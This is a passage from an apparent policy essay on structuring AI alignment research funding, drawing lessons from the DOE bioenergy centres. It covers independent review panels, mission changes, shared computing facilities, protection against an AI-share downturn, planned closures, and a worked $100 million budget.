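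Independent reviewers are hard to find because most of the field depends on one funder. BER had the same trouble with its visiting committees, and alignment could easily do worse. A funder could reserve about half the places on a panel for people from cryptography, statistics or software verification who have never had an alignment grant. They would miss some subtleties, but they would also question basic assumptions that insiders tend to stop questioning. The funder could also publish the reviews, with unpublished results removed, at almost no cost.

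Schmidt Sciences already warns applicants that a proposal is weak if it does not state what they would learn from failure. A centre could go further by recording at the start which result would make it abandon each line of work. In year three the panel would compare this list with the actual results.

Monthly milestones are poorly suited to open-ended alignment research. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports. This protects public money when a project has definite steps, but a theorist has few steps to report. Researchers must also cover their own costs until they are repaid. A nonprofit with ten staff who cost $350,000 a year each has to find about $290,000 every month. Paying in advance twice a year would remove that burden, and the funder could still audit the accounts.

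### Who may change the target

A director should be able to close a project and move its money to another, or shift money from salaries to computing, without asking the funder. Otherwise the award loses the flexibility that justifies its length. The DOE record suggests a stricter rule when the funder wants to change the mission, as DOE did in 2016. Before the new target takes effect, the funder should publish a short account of how close the work came to the old target and why the funder is dropping it. Without that account, nobody can test whether the change reflects learning or drift.

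Alignment research is more likely to drift from its purpose than bioenergy research was, since almost any work that improves a model can be presented as making it safer. The directors should also have to publish a list of the work they abandoned, which DOE never did for the bioenergy centres. Because the field has several teams and computing is expensive, a reliable record of failures might save more money than some of the successes.

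### Computing and model access as a shared facility

Several funders have begun to share equipment on a small scale. Schmidt Sciences offers computing, software engineers and credits for commercial models. The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million of cloud credits, according to DIGIT. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that combine grants, office space and computing.

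Unlike grants for computing, a facility would provide engineers to run long experiments and keep software working after a student leaves. It would also store old open-weight models with the results of past tests, so that comparisons across generations don't depend on one laboratory's disk, and it could negotiate access with the companies. The centres would get a guaranteed share of its capacity, as the Bioenergy Research Centers did at the Joint Genome Institute, and winners of short awards would apply for the rest through a form that takes an hour.

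The facility should avoid buying five years of computing at today's price. If the price fell by 20% a year, a budget spent evenly over the five years would buy about 64% more computing than the same money committed on the first day. Prices might also rise, since many buyers want the same chips. Renewing a one-year contract spreads the risk.

### Protecting the money

Bioenergy research has depended on a legislature that votes one year at a time and on an oil company that left when prices fell. Philanthropy carries a similar risk. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of the AI companies then rises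 and falls with the companies' own value.

A crash in AI shares would probably slow the companies too, making the research less urgent and partly offsetting the loss of funding. But the teams would still break up, and rebuilding them would take years. Funding from wealth that a company created also raises questions about the independence of researchers who investigate that company.

The simplest protection is for the funder to put the whole award into a separate account on the day it makes the grant, held in cash or short-term bonds rather than AI shares. The contract would let the funder take money back only for fraud or after a failed review. The funder would give up the freedom to change its mind, which BP kept and used. A government usually cannot bind its successors so firmly, but it may be able to pay a lump sum to an independent body that makes the later payments, if its budget rules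 allow. Otherwise, a second funder could agree to cover a year's gap.

Having several funders is safer than relying on one. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later. A modest share from a funder whose wealth comes from a different source would help more than adding the same amount to the largest grant.

### Ending an award

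No lead institution has ever lost its bioenergy centre, partly because closing one would have cost so much. A funder can make closures routine by planning them in advance. Teams that fail in year three would get a year's funding to finish papers, hand over their tools and find jobs. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives two years, which a small programme could not afford.

Every centre would compete openly at the end of year five, with the competition starting in year four to avoid the kind of gap that DOE's centres may face. It also seems fair to let a director close a centre early and keep the wind-down money. At present, a team that admits an idea has failed loses its income, which discourages such admissions.

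### A worked budget of $100 million

Take a funder with $100 million to spend over five years. That is less than one bioenergy centre received in its first five-year award, and less than Resolution's base grant, so the funder cannot hope to lead the field by size. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- A professional researcher costs $350,000 a year with salary, benefits and overheads, with no allowance for inflation.
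- A short award averages $500,000, close to the Alignment Project's average. It pays for one such researcher for about 17 months, or two doctoral students at $100,000 a year each for two and a half years.
- An hour on a modern graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs AI models, costs $2.50.
- The shared facility employs four engineers at the same cost as the researchers.

The first split favours long commitments. The alternative is for a funder who expects very rapid change.

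| | First split ($ million) | Alternative ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Centres, at $16 million each | 48 (three) | 16 (one) |
| Short awards, at $500,000 each | 20 (forty) | 44 (eighty-eight) |
| Shared computing and engineers | 20 | 30 |
| Reserve | 8 | 4 |
| Reviews and administration | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Researcher-years, centres | 137 | 46 |
| Researcher-years, short awards | 57 | 126 |

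In the first split, each centre has $3.2 million a year, which pays for nine researchers. The facility spends $1.4 million a year on engineers and $2.6 million on computing, enough to run about 120 GPUs continuously. That is plenty for experiments on small and medium-sized models but far too little to train a leading one. The funder makes ten short awards a year for the first four years, so that nearly all of them finish before the programme ends.

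If a centre fails its review after year three, $6.4 million of its award remains. Winding it down over a year at half funding would cost $1.6 million, and the other $4.8 million could start a replacement or pay for nine more short awards. When the centres' awards end, the reserve could fund all three for ten months while a new competition finishes, which would cover a gap like the one DOE faces in 2027. If there is no gap, the reserve goes to short awards.

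The alternative pays for fewer researcher-years, 171 against 194, because it spends more on computing and has more applications to review. But it funds 88 separate projects, which the funder can change every year as AI models change, and its facility can run about 210 GPUs. The single centre runs the long comparisons and maintains the tools that researchers on short awards would neglect.

There is clear demand for short awards. In the Alignment Project, AISI turned down 41 shortlisted projects, which would have cost about $25 million at the average award. The $20 million in the first split would cover most of a similar list, though some of the 41 presumably deserved rejection. Five-year commitments are scarcer. No award with a published term, whatever its size, runs beyond three years, and a small funder adds most by funding what the large one doesn't. That favours the first split for anyone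 who thinks a line of work has a 20% or lower chance of becoming worthless each year. At 40%, few long projects would be worth funding, and the alternative is better.

The weakest assumption is the cost per researcher. Resolution pays well above usual nonprofit and university salaries to compete with AI companies. If a good researcher costs $700,000 a year, each of the three centres shrinks to four or five people, too few to include theorists, experimenters and engineers. The funder should then support two centres of seven people each, even though this means backing only two views of the problem.
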